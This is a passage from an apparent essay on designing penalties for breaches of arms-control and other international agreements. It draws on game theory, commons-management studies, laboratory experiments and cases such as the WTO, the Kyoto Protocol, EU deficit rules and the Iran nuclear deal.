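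When penalties are capped and some parties are hard to deter, graduation can be useful because a lighter penalty for a small breach can prevent a large one. In the earlier example, one party gains twice as much as others from every breach. If the cap is 19 and every breach carries the full penalty, this party expects to gain 0.1 from the slight breach and 0.8 from the tenfold one, so it chooses the tenfold one. Cutting the penalty for the slight breach to 11 raises the party's expected gain from it to 0.9, so the party switches to the slight breach, a 10 per cent overrun. An ordinary party still complies, because 11 is more than the 10 needed to deter it.

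The same example shows how easily this advantage disappears. If the cap is 20 or more, a flat penalty deters everybody. If it is 18, the highly tempted party gains 1.6 from a tenfold breach, and the penalty for the slight breach would have to fall below 4 for that party to choose it instead. A penalty that low would not deter ordinary parties, who would all start to overrun by 10 per cent. Their overruns may still be worth accepting if tenfold breaches are dangerous enough and slight ones nearly harmless.

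Uncertainty about the other party's motives is probably the best general reason for graduating penalties. The theorem assumes complete information, as does most of Pearce's survey, so each party knows what the others want. The designers can then make every breach unprofitable, and only false alarms lead to punishment. If some parties will cheat whatever the designers do, the penalties also apply to real breaches, and it matters which breaches those parties choose.

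A party's motives can also change. In a model by Escobar and Llanes (2016), one player has private information about its own payoffs, which vary over time, and the players can't talk to each other. An apparent break in cooperation, such as a price cut or a default, can signal that circumstances have changed, which may benefit the relationship. A light penalty for small breaches would leave room for such signals, which an extreme penalty would suppress. Unlike the players in the model, governments can talk to each other, but they may not believe what they hear.

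Evidence from criminal justice gives some support to marginal deterrence. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) combined sentencing data from a representative sample of US inmates with differences between states over 50 years. They found that steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes, as one would expect if offenders respond to the difference between penalties. But other differences between states might account for part of the pattern, and criminals face police and courts that can impose a sentence on them, while governments generally do not.

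Raising penalties for repeat offences can interfere with scaling them to the size of the breach. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* shows that trying to do both may make the schedule inconsistent. For example, a third slight breach might carry a heavier penalty than a first tenfold one, so a party with two previous offences would have less reason to keep the next one small.

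### Proportionality as deterrence and as fairness

In a theory of deterrence, a penalty is proportionate if it is just large enough to make a breach unprofitable. Its size depends on the gain from the breach and on the monitor's error rates. As a principle of fairness, proportionality usually means that the penalty should match the gravity of the wrong. A legal rule may instead compare the sanction with the injury to the other parties. Under the fairness and legal standards, the penalty does not depend on how likely the violator was to escape detection.

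Becker takes the maxim that the punishment should fit the crime to mean near-certain conviction with a penalty equal to the harm. He objects that this ignores the cost of catching and punishing people. With an agreed limit, near-certain detection may also be technically impossible, especially for small breaches.

The difference is clearest for the slight breach in the three-size example. Without false alarms, deterring it requires a penalty of 10, the same as for exceeding the limit tenfold, which few people would consider fair. Suppose that the slight breach harms the other side by 1.5 and that a legal rule caps the penalty at the harm. At a detection rate of 0.1, the expected penalty is then at most 0.15, less than the gain of 1. The parties would have to either raise the detection rate to about 0.67 or tolerate the breach.

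The two standards are much easier to reconcile for the tenfold breach. If it causes harm of 40, a penalty of 10 is enough to deter it and is well within what the rule allows. The parties could raise the penalty to 20, which would also deter a party with twice the usual gain.

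## Warnings, repeat breaches and forgiveness

A penalty can depend on a party's record as well as on the size of its latest breach. A single alarm may come from a faulty sensor, and a single real overrun may be an accident, but neither should happen to a compliant party much more often than expected by chance. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, worked out how a court could use a defendant's record in this way. His examples include a taxpayer who omits a source of income and swears he forgot it, and a driver whose headlight may have failed just after he checked it.

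In Rubinstein's game, a person either tries to avoid a harmful act or commits it deliberately. The act can still happen by accident, with a known probability α, and the court sees the act but not the intention. If the game is played once, the court has to choose between punishing unlucky people and letting deliberate offenders off. If it is repeated forever, the court can instead convict only when the act has just happened and the person's past rate of offences exceeds α by more than a certain margin.

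The margin has to shrink as the record gets longer, but not too fast. If there is no margin, an innocent person's average keeps drifting above α by chance, and the court never stops punishing him. If the margin stays at 2 percentage points, a person can deliberately offend in an extra 1 per cent of periods forever, and the court will punish him only a finite number of times. Rubinstein's margin after t periods is

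√(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1. It comes from a theorem about how far the running average of independent chance events strays from its mean. With this margin, the court punishes an innocent person only finitely often, and deliberate offending brings no lasting gain.

The accidents in Rubinstein's model are real offences, but the same calculation applies to false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and k = 1.1, the parties would tolerate an alarm rate of up to 12.6 per cent after 20 checks, 9.0 per cent after 100 and 6.4 per cent after 1,000.

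A party with a long good record can then cheat for a while without being punished. Suppose a party has complied through 100 quarterly checks, with five false alarms, and then starts to cheat against a monitor that detects half of all breaches. Its alarm rate will take about ten more checks, or two and a half years, to exceed the margin. This delay doesn't matter in Rubinstein's model, where people care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, which a few years of gains from cheating don't change. It would matter to real governments, so a practical rule should probably count only recent alarms.

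### Two alarms in four checks

Suppose inspectors check a party every quarter, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, and errors in different quarters are independent. The parties could punish after one alarm in the year, or wait for two or three. For the last column, suppose also that 2 per cent of parties cheat all year and the rest comply.

| Alarms needed for punishment | Chance of punishing a compliant party | Chance of punishing a year-round cheat | Chance that a punished party is guilty |
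|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 94% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 31% | 93% |

Waiting for a second alarm before punishing spares about twelve in thirteen of the compliant parties that a one-alarm rule would punish, but it also lets off about a quarter of the cheats that rule would catch. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken deterrence in the same way. By that measure, the second alarm weakens deterrence slightly, because the gap between a cheat's and a compliant party's probability of punishment falls from 75 to 67 percentage points. The parties can offset this with a slightly heavier penalty, and the gain for compliant parties is much larger than the loss of deterrence.

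Waiting for a second alarm gives a cheating party about six more months, because it sets off its first alarm after two checks on average and its second after four. The extra time may be harmless if the party is slowly building a few surplus warheads, but not if its first success would be decisive.

The two-alarm rule is also weak against brief cheating. Suppose a breach is worth 2 per quarter and the parties see the results only at the end of the year. A penalty of about 12 deters year-round cheating. But a party that cheats in just one quarter raises its chance of punishment only from 1.4 to 7.5 per cent, so deterring it takes a penalty of about 33. Even with this larger penalty, a compliant party expects to lose only 0.46 a year, compared with 0.89 if every alarm brought the smallest penalty that deters cheating. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom found this advantage of holding evidence back.

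All this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that one compliant party in fifty has a building that sets off the sensors as often as cheating would. The chance that a randomly chosen compliant party has two alarms in a year then roughly doubles, from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent, and nearly all of the additional punishments fall on those few parties. Waiting for a third or fourth alarm would not clear them. Inspectors should therefore check their own equipment as well as the suspect after a first alarm.

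### Is the first breach free?

Responding to a first alarm with only a warning lets every party cheat once without penalty if the parties publish results every quarter and clear the record each January. A party with no alarms by September can cheat in the last quarter, because one alarm won't bring a penalty.

A warning that outlasts the calendar year removes this loophole. Suppose an alarm against a party with a clean record brings no penalty but puts the party on warning. The warning ends after a fixed number of checks without an alarm, but another alarm before then brings a penalty and restarts the warning. After the first alarm, the party therefore risks being penalized for a false alarm even if it complies from then on. If the warning lasts long enough and the penalty is heavy enough, this risk alone deters the first breach.

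The table gives the smallest penalty that does so for the same monitor and a gain of 2, ignoring discounting.

| Length of warning | Penalty for an alarm during the warning | How often a compliant party pays it |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings (a penalty for every alarm) | 4.4 | Every 5 years |
| 3 years | 9.7 | Every 11 years |
| 2 years | 13.2 | Every 15 years |
| 9 months | 31 | Every 35 years |

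Quick forgiveness requires a very heavy penalty for the second alarm, but a modest penalty for the first can reduce it. If the first alarm carries a penalty of 2 and the warning lasts three years, the penalty required for a later alarm falls from 9.7 to 7.3.

Warnings of this kind don't reduce the total loss from false alarms. A compliant party loses an average of 0.22 per check in every row, because it is penalized less often but more heavily each time. The earlier formula for a shared public alarm gives the same loss. To reduce this loss, the parties have to either improve the evidence, for instance by inspecting more closely after the first alarm, or keep results secret for a while.

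The stronger case for warnings is that some parties may be more tempted to cheat than others. Suppose a breach is worth 3 to one party instead of 2. If every alarm carries a penalty of 4.4, this party cheats all the time. With three-year warnings and a penalty of 9.7, it cheats only while its record is clean. Its cheating sets off an alarm after two checks on average, and it then complies for about 17 checks until the warning ends, so it cheats about a tenth of the time. A penalty of 6.7 for every alarm would stop it from cheating altogether, but would raise a compliant party's loss from 0.22 to 0.33 per check. To set that penalty, the parties would also have to know in advance how tempted the more tempted party was.

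Iwasa and Lee (2013) make a similar claim in the title of their article, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. If everyone gains the same amount from a breach, a single well-chosen penalty is usually enough. If people gain different amounts, a record of breaches becomes useful because it gradually shows who is hard to deter.

If a first breach brings only a warning, the threat of harsher penalties afterwards won't deter a party that doesn't care about its future record, such as a government that expects to leave the agreement next year or to lose power. Only a penalty for the first alarm can deter such a party.

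### Light first fines in farming communities

The best-known field evidence for graduated sanctions comes from communities that share forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom proposed eight design principles that seemed to be common to the arrangements that lasted. The fifth is that people who break the rules are likely to face sanctions from other users, or from officials who answer to those users, and that these sanctions are graduated by the seriousness and context of the offence.

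Ostrom's cases included Spanish irrigation communities, where farmers on the same canals had met for at least 550 years to revise their rules, choose officials and set fines. *Let the Punishment Fit the Criminal* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2018) quotes the historian Thomas Glick, who wrote that fines in medieval Castellón, in the same region, came to "a few pennies at the most" and varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Ostrom thought light fines could be enough if offenders also faced shame and ostracism.

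Donna and Espín-Sánchez give another explanation, based on trials for water theft in the Spanish town of Mula between 1851 and 1948. Farmers there bought water at auction, and a thief only had to open the gate between the canal and his land. Judges could fine him up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wage, but the average fine was 5 pesetas, a day's wage, plus the value of the water. They were lenient with first offenders and harsher with repeat offenders. Theft was rare, even though Donna and Espín-Sánchez say it carried little moral stigma.

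They argue that farmers had a strong reason to avoid a first theft even though the fine was small, because it used up leniency they might need more in a drought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first theft brings no fine and any later one brings a fine of 15. Stolen water is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in a drought, and one year in five is a drought. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance to steal without a fine in the next drought is worth about 6.4. Stealing in an ordinary year would give up that chance for water worth only 2, so the farmer waits.

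In Donna and Espín-Sánchez's model, judges don't want to prevent every theft, because a poor farmer who can't afford water in a drought would lose his trees if he didn't steal. A farmer's record of past offences helps judges distinguish need from greed. One heavy rain ends a farmer's need for water, but a greedy farmer stays greedy, so he is more likely to come back to court.

This is good evidence that light first penalties can coexist with few offences, but these offences were easier to detect than those arms inspectors look for. Anyone could see a flooded field, and Donna and Espín-Sánchez treat detection as certain. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how to respond to an alarm that may be false. Penalties also did not escalate everywhere. Glick found repeat offenders in Castellón, some of whom reoffended within the same year, and none received a heavy punishment.

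Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's principles against later research. They collected 91 studies and coded 77 separate cases. For graduated sanctions, 36 cases reported both whether the community had them and whether it managed its resource successfully:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions** | 13 | 7 |
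| **No graduated sanctions** | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 per cent of the time, and those without them 25 per cent. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p-value 0.019). Cox and colleagues call the principle of graduated sanctions "moderately well supported". In their review, 25 cases fit it and 11 didn't. The evidence is much stronger for the principle that monitors should belong to the community or answer to it, which 35 cases fit and three didn't.

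These figures don't directly compare graduated penalties with fixed ones. A community without graduated sanctions may have had a flat fine or no working sanctions at all, and the lack of working sanctions could account for many of the 12 failures in the bottom row. Communities may also change their enforcement because things are going badly. One study in the review found that Indian villages with forest guards had worse forests, and concluded that villagers hired guards when their forests were already in poor condition.

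A written schedule of graduated sanctions isn't enough either. Researchers compared three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that all had graduated sanctions in their formal rules, and only the successful one applied them strictly. The social scientist Frances Cleaver has questioned whether close communities need sanctions at all. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, she found that people would rather spend time reaching consensus than punish each other. The village that managed its water best also had the liveliest social life, but rival governments can't rely on a shared social life in this way.

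### Laboratory games with accidental defections

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how often accidents happen and see what players intended. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. An observed defection was thus an alarm with p = 0.875 and q = 0.125, a likelihood ratio of 7.

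Experienced subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit was only 3 points, where theory predicted no cooperation, and in 49 to 61 per cent when it was higher. In the higher-benefit treatments, subjects cooperated about two-thirds of the time in the round after a partner's first defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues varied the error rate in the game with the highest benefit. A player was *lenient* if he kept cooperating after a first defection, and *forgiving* if he cooperated again after he had begun to punish.

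| Error rate | Lenient responses | Forgiving responses | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Subjects were more lenient when they knew that accidents happened, but their leniency didn't rise steadily as accidents became more common. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that leniency was higher at the lower error rate. Generosity doesn't seem to explain the results, because subjects who gave more money to strangers in a separate game were no more lenient.

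Leniency also raised estimated earnings. The experimenters estimated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that subjects seemed to play. With an error rate of 1 in 8 and the highest benefit, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would earn 29.7 points per game. Ordinary tit for tat would earn 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Almost a quarter of the subjects nevertheless seemed to defect constantly. Some of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more.

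The experiment also directly tests whether players take advantage of an unpunished first breach. A player could exploit lenient partners by defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy, but hardly anybody tried this. The best cooperative strategy would have earned 5.3 per cent less than the best strategy of this kind when the benefit was 4 points, 0.9 per cent less when it was 5 and 0.2 per cent less when it was 8.

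That is encouraging, but it probably understates the risk that parties to a treaty will exploit leniency. Players in the experiment didn't know whether their next partner would be lenient or strict, whereas a treaty's penalties are usually known in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that if everyone is known to play tit for two tats, a player can do better by defecting every other round. A published two-alarm rule needs a lasting warning to prevent parties from exploiting it in the same way.

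The exact strategies subjects used are open to dispute. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that a strategy they call Payback accounts for most of the play that looked like tit for tat. Unlike tit for tat, Payback can be part of an equilibrium.

People may also find it harder to keep a record when they can't tell who was responsible. In an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, subjects saw only a noisy number that was equally likely to be bad whichever of the two players had defected. They mostly reacted to the latest number and ignored earlier ones, except when there was no noise. If governments behave similarly, they are unlikely to weigh a series of ambiguous alarms properly unless an agreed rule requires it.

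Other experiments, in which subjects could pay to fine each other, suggest that punishing on poor evidence can do harm. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) found that people punished readily even when their information about others' contributions to a common fund was inaccurate or worthless. With substantial noise, the fines failed to produce high contributions and left groups worse off than groups that couldn't fine at all. *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) compared fines of different severity. Heavier fines raised average earnings when subjects could see contributions accurately. When they couldn't, moderate fines lowered earnings, and severe fines only brought them back to roughly the level of groups without fines. This is some evidence against moderate fines, but the fines were moderate for every offence,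 including repeat ones. We can't infer from either result how groups would do if they had to wait for a second alarm before fining anyone.

van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested escalation by repetition more directly. Their subjects shared a common resource and could punish those who took too much. Under graduated sanctions, the penalty depended on the offender's history, while strict sanctions made no such allowance. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. There was also partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when the group chooses them itself.

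### From villages and students to governments

The experiments show that some people who know that accidents happen will forgive a first offence and benefit from doing so, but they can't show how large a penalty a government needs to fear. The Harvard subjects earned $22 on average and played anonymously for about eight rounds with each partner. A partner could lower their score by at most 2 points in one round, and they could always recover later. A government that misjudges one breach of an arms limit may not get a chance to recover. It also decides through ministers, generals and legislators, some of whom may have built their careers on distrust of the other side.

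Villages are closer to governments in that their members expect to deal with each other for generations and have a great deal to lose. But a water thief in Mula faced a court that could make him pay, and he couldn't leave with his land or make his field look dry. A government can spend years lowering p, and may use a warning to learn which of its activities triggered it.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the students knew the error rate, q. Suppose A set off two alarms in four checks, and A believes q is 0.05 while B believes it is 0.01. The chance of two or more false alarms in a year would be 1.4 per cent by A's figure and 0.06 per cent by B's. If both sides start from a 2 per cent chance of cheating, A should concede that an outsider might put the chance of its guilt at 50 per cent, while B will put it at 96 per cent. They could both be honest and still disagree about whether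 A deserves a second warning or a heavy penalty. The two sides should settle q before the limit takes effect, by running the monitors for a while at sites that both know to be compliant.

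## Whether the punisher will carry out the sanction

A violator may escape punishment even after inspectors have proved an undisputed breach, if the other side prefers to ignore it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in January 1961, when the arms control debate was mostly about detecting violations. His *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", argued that even excellent inspections won't deter a government that thinks it can absorb or deflect the reaction. He had already made the case in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

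Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* A restorative response only brings back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. This hardly threatens a government that sees little value in the agreement. Suppose it gains 2 from an undetected breach and nothing from a detected one. With a detection rate of 0.8, it still expects to gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before. In this example, a net loss of 0.5 after detection would be enough to deter it.

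To punish a violation, the injured side must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". He doubted that governments would keep this up, because they might have other policies towards the violator that seemed more important than punishing something already done. He also thought people around the world would soon forget the violation.

### Why punishers hold back

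A government may not carry out a sanction that also hurts itself. Suppose a sanction lowers B's payoff by 4 once but makes A comply again, and that without it A would cheat forever. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, B would then get 3 instead of 1 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 18 today, so B should impose the sanction. At 0.5, the gain is worth only 2, which is less than B loses by imposing the sanction. A leader who expects to lose office soon may well discount the future that heavily.

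Reluctance to punish violations has affected large arms agreements. One example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships between the world wars. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most Japanese violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those that officials knew about or suspected.

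If several governments could punish a violator, each may wait for another to do it. Suppose that one sanction is enough, that whoever imposes it loses 1, and that every government, including that one, gains 4 from it. In the symmetric equilibrium, all the governments hold back with the same probability, which leaves each indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody acts is about 6 per cent with two governments and about 19 per cent with six, even though the larger group has much more to gain in total.

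Real governments also gain unequally from enforcement. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, while East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to question American evidence than to join in punishment. International fisheries had a similar problem, because no state wanted to restrain its own fishermen when others were likely to ignore the rules. According to Downs and colleagues, enforcement became much easier once coastal states controlled the waters within 200 miles of their shores. This gave one government both the authority and a reason to act in each stretch of sea.

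The remaining obstacle is that once a breach is over, both parties may do better by agreeing to waive the sanction. This can happen even when there are only two parties and each would carry out the sanction if it expected the other to do so.

### A punishment that the victim wants to impose

Under grim trigger, a breach by A leaves each party with 1 per period from then on, a discounted total of 10 at δ = 0.9, whereas a fresh start would give each 30. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are therefore sceptical of punishments that hurt both players. They argue that players who believe they can sustain cooperation won't abandon it just because one of them cheated once, even if they had agreed to. Myerson's two-round game has the same weakness. After aggression in the first round, the players are supposed to accept 2 each in the second, although they could talk and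 settle on 5 each.

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would survive this objection. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that cooperation can survive if the victim profits from the punishment.

Suppose A cheats once. In the next period A must comply while B cheats, and after this round of penance both comply again.

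| | Breach | Penance | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's payoff** | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **B's payoff** | 0 | 5 | 3 |

At δ = 0.9, cheating once and then doing penance is worth 29.3 to A, compared with 30 for steady compliance, so A doesn't cheat. If A cheats anyway, B gets 32 from then on by insisting on penance and 30 by overlooking the breach, so B doesn't want to renegotiate. A does, but it can't offer B anything better within the agreement. If A refuses to do penance, both cheat in that period and A owes the same penance in the next. Refusing is worth 25.3 to A and accepting 27, so A accepts.

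One round of penance is enough if δ is at least 2/3. If the parties can use a public lottery to decide whether to add rounds, the arrangement works for any δ of 1/2 or more. Grim trigger works over the same range, so the parties' ability to renegotiate does not make cooperation harder to sustain in this game.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. For sufficiently patient players, it is roughly enough that each potential violator has a punishment with two properties. The other party must get at least as much during the punishment as it does under the agreement, and the violator must get less than it does under the agreement even if it resists. In the example, B gets 5 rather than 3, and A can get at most 1. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on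 “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the original proof and corrected it with slightly stricter conditions. They don't affect this example, which we can check directly.)

In other games, fewer agreements are possible when the parties can renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that choose how much to produce and collude to maximize their joint profit. Each firm must get at least about a ninth of that profit, or almost a third if the firms compete on price instead. When one firm already gets nearly all the profit, no punishment can keep the other firm's profit low enough while leaving the first as well off as before. By analogy, a very lopsided arms limit may be hard to enforce even if both sides prefer it to no limit.

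Penance also reduces the damage from false alarms. A round of penance gives the parties 5 between them instead of 6, while a mutual suspension gives them only 2. With the usual monitor (p = 0.5, q = 0.05), one round is too little to deter cheating, because it raises a cheat's expected loss by only about 0.45 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.2, less than the gain of 2. Two rounds raise it by about 2.3, which is enough. But like compensation, penance gives B a reason to want alarms against A.

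A government that has just cheated might not accept a period in which only its rival is allowed to exceed the limit. The rival might not use that permission either, if building extra warheads takes ten years or it doesn't want them. Money, trade concessions or a temporarily lower limit for the violator could serve the same purpose, if the rival is better off collecting the penalty than waiving it.

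### The dispute over whether treaties need enforcement

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break agreements because they expect to gain, as the discussion so far has assumed. Officials usually follow a treaty by default, because recalculating whether each rule is worth following would take too much effort. The treaty already reflects their government's interests, since it helped to negotiate the terms, and most officials feel some obligation to keep the law. When governments do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time needed to change an economy. Sanctions are expensive and rarely used, so Chayes and Chayes prefer to clarify the rules, help weaker governments and make conduct more visible.

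Chayes and Chayes's best example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to reduce the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. An expert group concluded that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. A fine would not have provided that help. In arms control, Chayes and Chayes regard nearly all the violations that the United States alleged against the Soviet Union as open to honest dispute. The exception is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which breached the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

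The Krasnoyarsk case also gives some support to the other side. The treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union first built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. It then built the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought American silence had contributed to the choice of site.

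Downs and colleagues accept that governments usually comply, but attribute this largely to which treaties governments choose. They compare governments to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing and plays only easy pieces. The orchestra may make few mistakes, but that doesn't show rehearsals are unnecessary. They argue that the relevant measure is a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

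Their tariff model shows why deeper cuts are harder to enforce. Without an agreement, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff. At a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

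Downs and colleagues first take their evidence from arms control. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. The next agreement, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The deep cuts agreed around 1990 came with little provision for enforcement, which seems to contradict their thesis. They reply that the collapse of Soviet power had changed what Moscow would have done anyway. That may be right, but it shows how hard depth is to measure, because measuring it always requires estimating what would have happened without the treaty.

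Oil pollution at sea is a better test, because the rules changed while the problem stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied despite the cost. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. They could also detain a ship that didn't, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The change in rules doesn't show how much visibility and punishment each contributed.

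Managers and enforcers are probably thinking of different breaches. A government that can't count its emissions needs help, and punishing it would be a mistake, like punishing after a false alarm. But a strict limit on weapons gives each party a strong reason to cheat, so a good record under easy treaties is weak evidence that parties would obey such a limit without sanctions. Deep agreements often have strong enforcement, but that doesn't prove they need it, because governments that want an ambitious agreement may be readier to accept penalties.

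### Four penalties in practice

The rules in the table each specified a penalty in advance, and each left somebody a way to avoid it.

| Rule | Trigger | Penalty | Remaining discretion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World Trade Organization (WTO)** | Failure to comply with a ruling in time | Trade retaliation equivalent to the harm | The winner decides whether to retaliate | Some violators complied, others didn't |
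| **Kyoto Protocol** | Emissions above the limit for 2008–2012 | 1.3 tonnes off the next limit for each excess tonne | A country can leave or seek a looser next limit | Canada left before the period ended |
| **EU fiscal rules in 2016** | An excessive deficit and no effective action | Fine of 0.2% of GDP | The European Commission can recommend less | Spain and Portugal paid nothing |
| **UN sanctions on Iran** | A party's notice of significant non-performance | Return of all earlier UN sanctions | Each party decides whether to give notice | Sanctions returned in 2025 |

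Before 1995, either party to a trade dispute could veto both the ruling and the retaliation. Downs and colleagues count one use of sanctions in that period. When governments created the WTO, they reversed the rule, so approval is now automatic unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments of the 1990s without this change.

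The penalty normally matches the harm to the country that wins the case, but Downs and colleagues insist that a deterrent has to match the violator's gain. Suppose a tariff benefits the government that imposes it by 3 a year and harms an exporter by 2. If retaliation takes away 2, the government still gains 1 a year. It also keeps the full 3 a year while the case lasts, because retaliation doesn't cover past harm. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders deliberately set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow it occasionally, because any of them may one day need to protect an industry to win an election.

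Governments that win the right to retaliate in a trade dispute do not always use it. In 1999 the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on about $117 million worth of European goods a year because the EU had banned beef from hormone-treated cattle. The EU kept the ban, and the two sides later settled for a larger quota of hormone-free beef. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against EU banana rules in 2000 but never did so. It is a small economy that depends on imports, so higher tariffs would have done more harm to Ecuador than to the EU.

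The EU used a graduated sanction against an American tax break for exporters. It had permission to retaliate by up to $4 billion a year, but began in March 2004 with a 5 per cent surcharge on selected goods and raised it by one percentage point a month. Congress voted to repeal the tax break that October. Congress had been considering replacements before the surcharge began, so the sanction may only have hastened the repeal.

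The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases after December 2019. A losing government could then prevent automatic approval of the winner's retaliation by appealing, because the appeal left the case unresolved.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would have had the excess, plus 30 per cent, deducted from its next limit. This resembled penance, because the violator would have had to cut more while others carried on as before. The extra 30 per cent worked like interest, at about 5.4 per cent a year over a five-year period. But the parties had not yet agreed on the next limits when the first period began, so a country that expected a deduction of 13 units could cancel it by negotiating a limit 13 units higher.

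Canada had promised to keep its emissions 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 per cent above that level. If 1990 emissions are set at 100, the limit was 94 and the excess was 23, so the deduction would have been about 30. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended. Its government objected that the protocol didn't limit emissions from the United States or China, so Canada might have left even without the penalty.

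A violator will not accept a penalty that would harm it more than leaving the agreement. Canada could leave and lose little because it would still benefit from other countries' emission cuts. In a two-party arms limit, if one party leaves, the other normally stops restraining itself too. At δ = 0.9, each party would then lose 18 in the usual example.

EU governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In 2003 their finance ministers shelved proceedings against France and Germany. In 2011 the EU tried to prevent a repeat by making fines recommended by the Commission, its executive, take effect unless a large majority of governments votes against them.

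In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Spain's standard fine would have been about €2 billion. The Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, citing their reform efforts and the difficult economic situation, and the ministers accepted this. The new voting rule made no difference because it protected only fines the Commission chose to propose.

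A fine would also have increased both countries' deficits, which gave everyone a reason to settle for new deadlines. Portugal's deficit fell below 3 per cent of GDP in 2016 and Spain's in 2018, so leniency didn't end their efforts, though other governments may have learned from it not to fear the fine. The EU had been less forgiving of deception, and in 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. The Commission may find it easier to recommend the smaller fines introduced by a 2024 reform, which are up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months until the government acts.

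The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Its drafters wanted to prevent Russia or China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. Once a party gave notice of significant non-performance, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to continue the relief. If it didn't, all the earlier UN sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore force their return by vetoing continued relief, and no other permanent member could block it.

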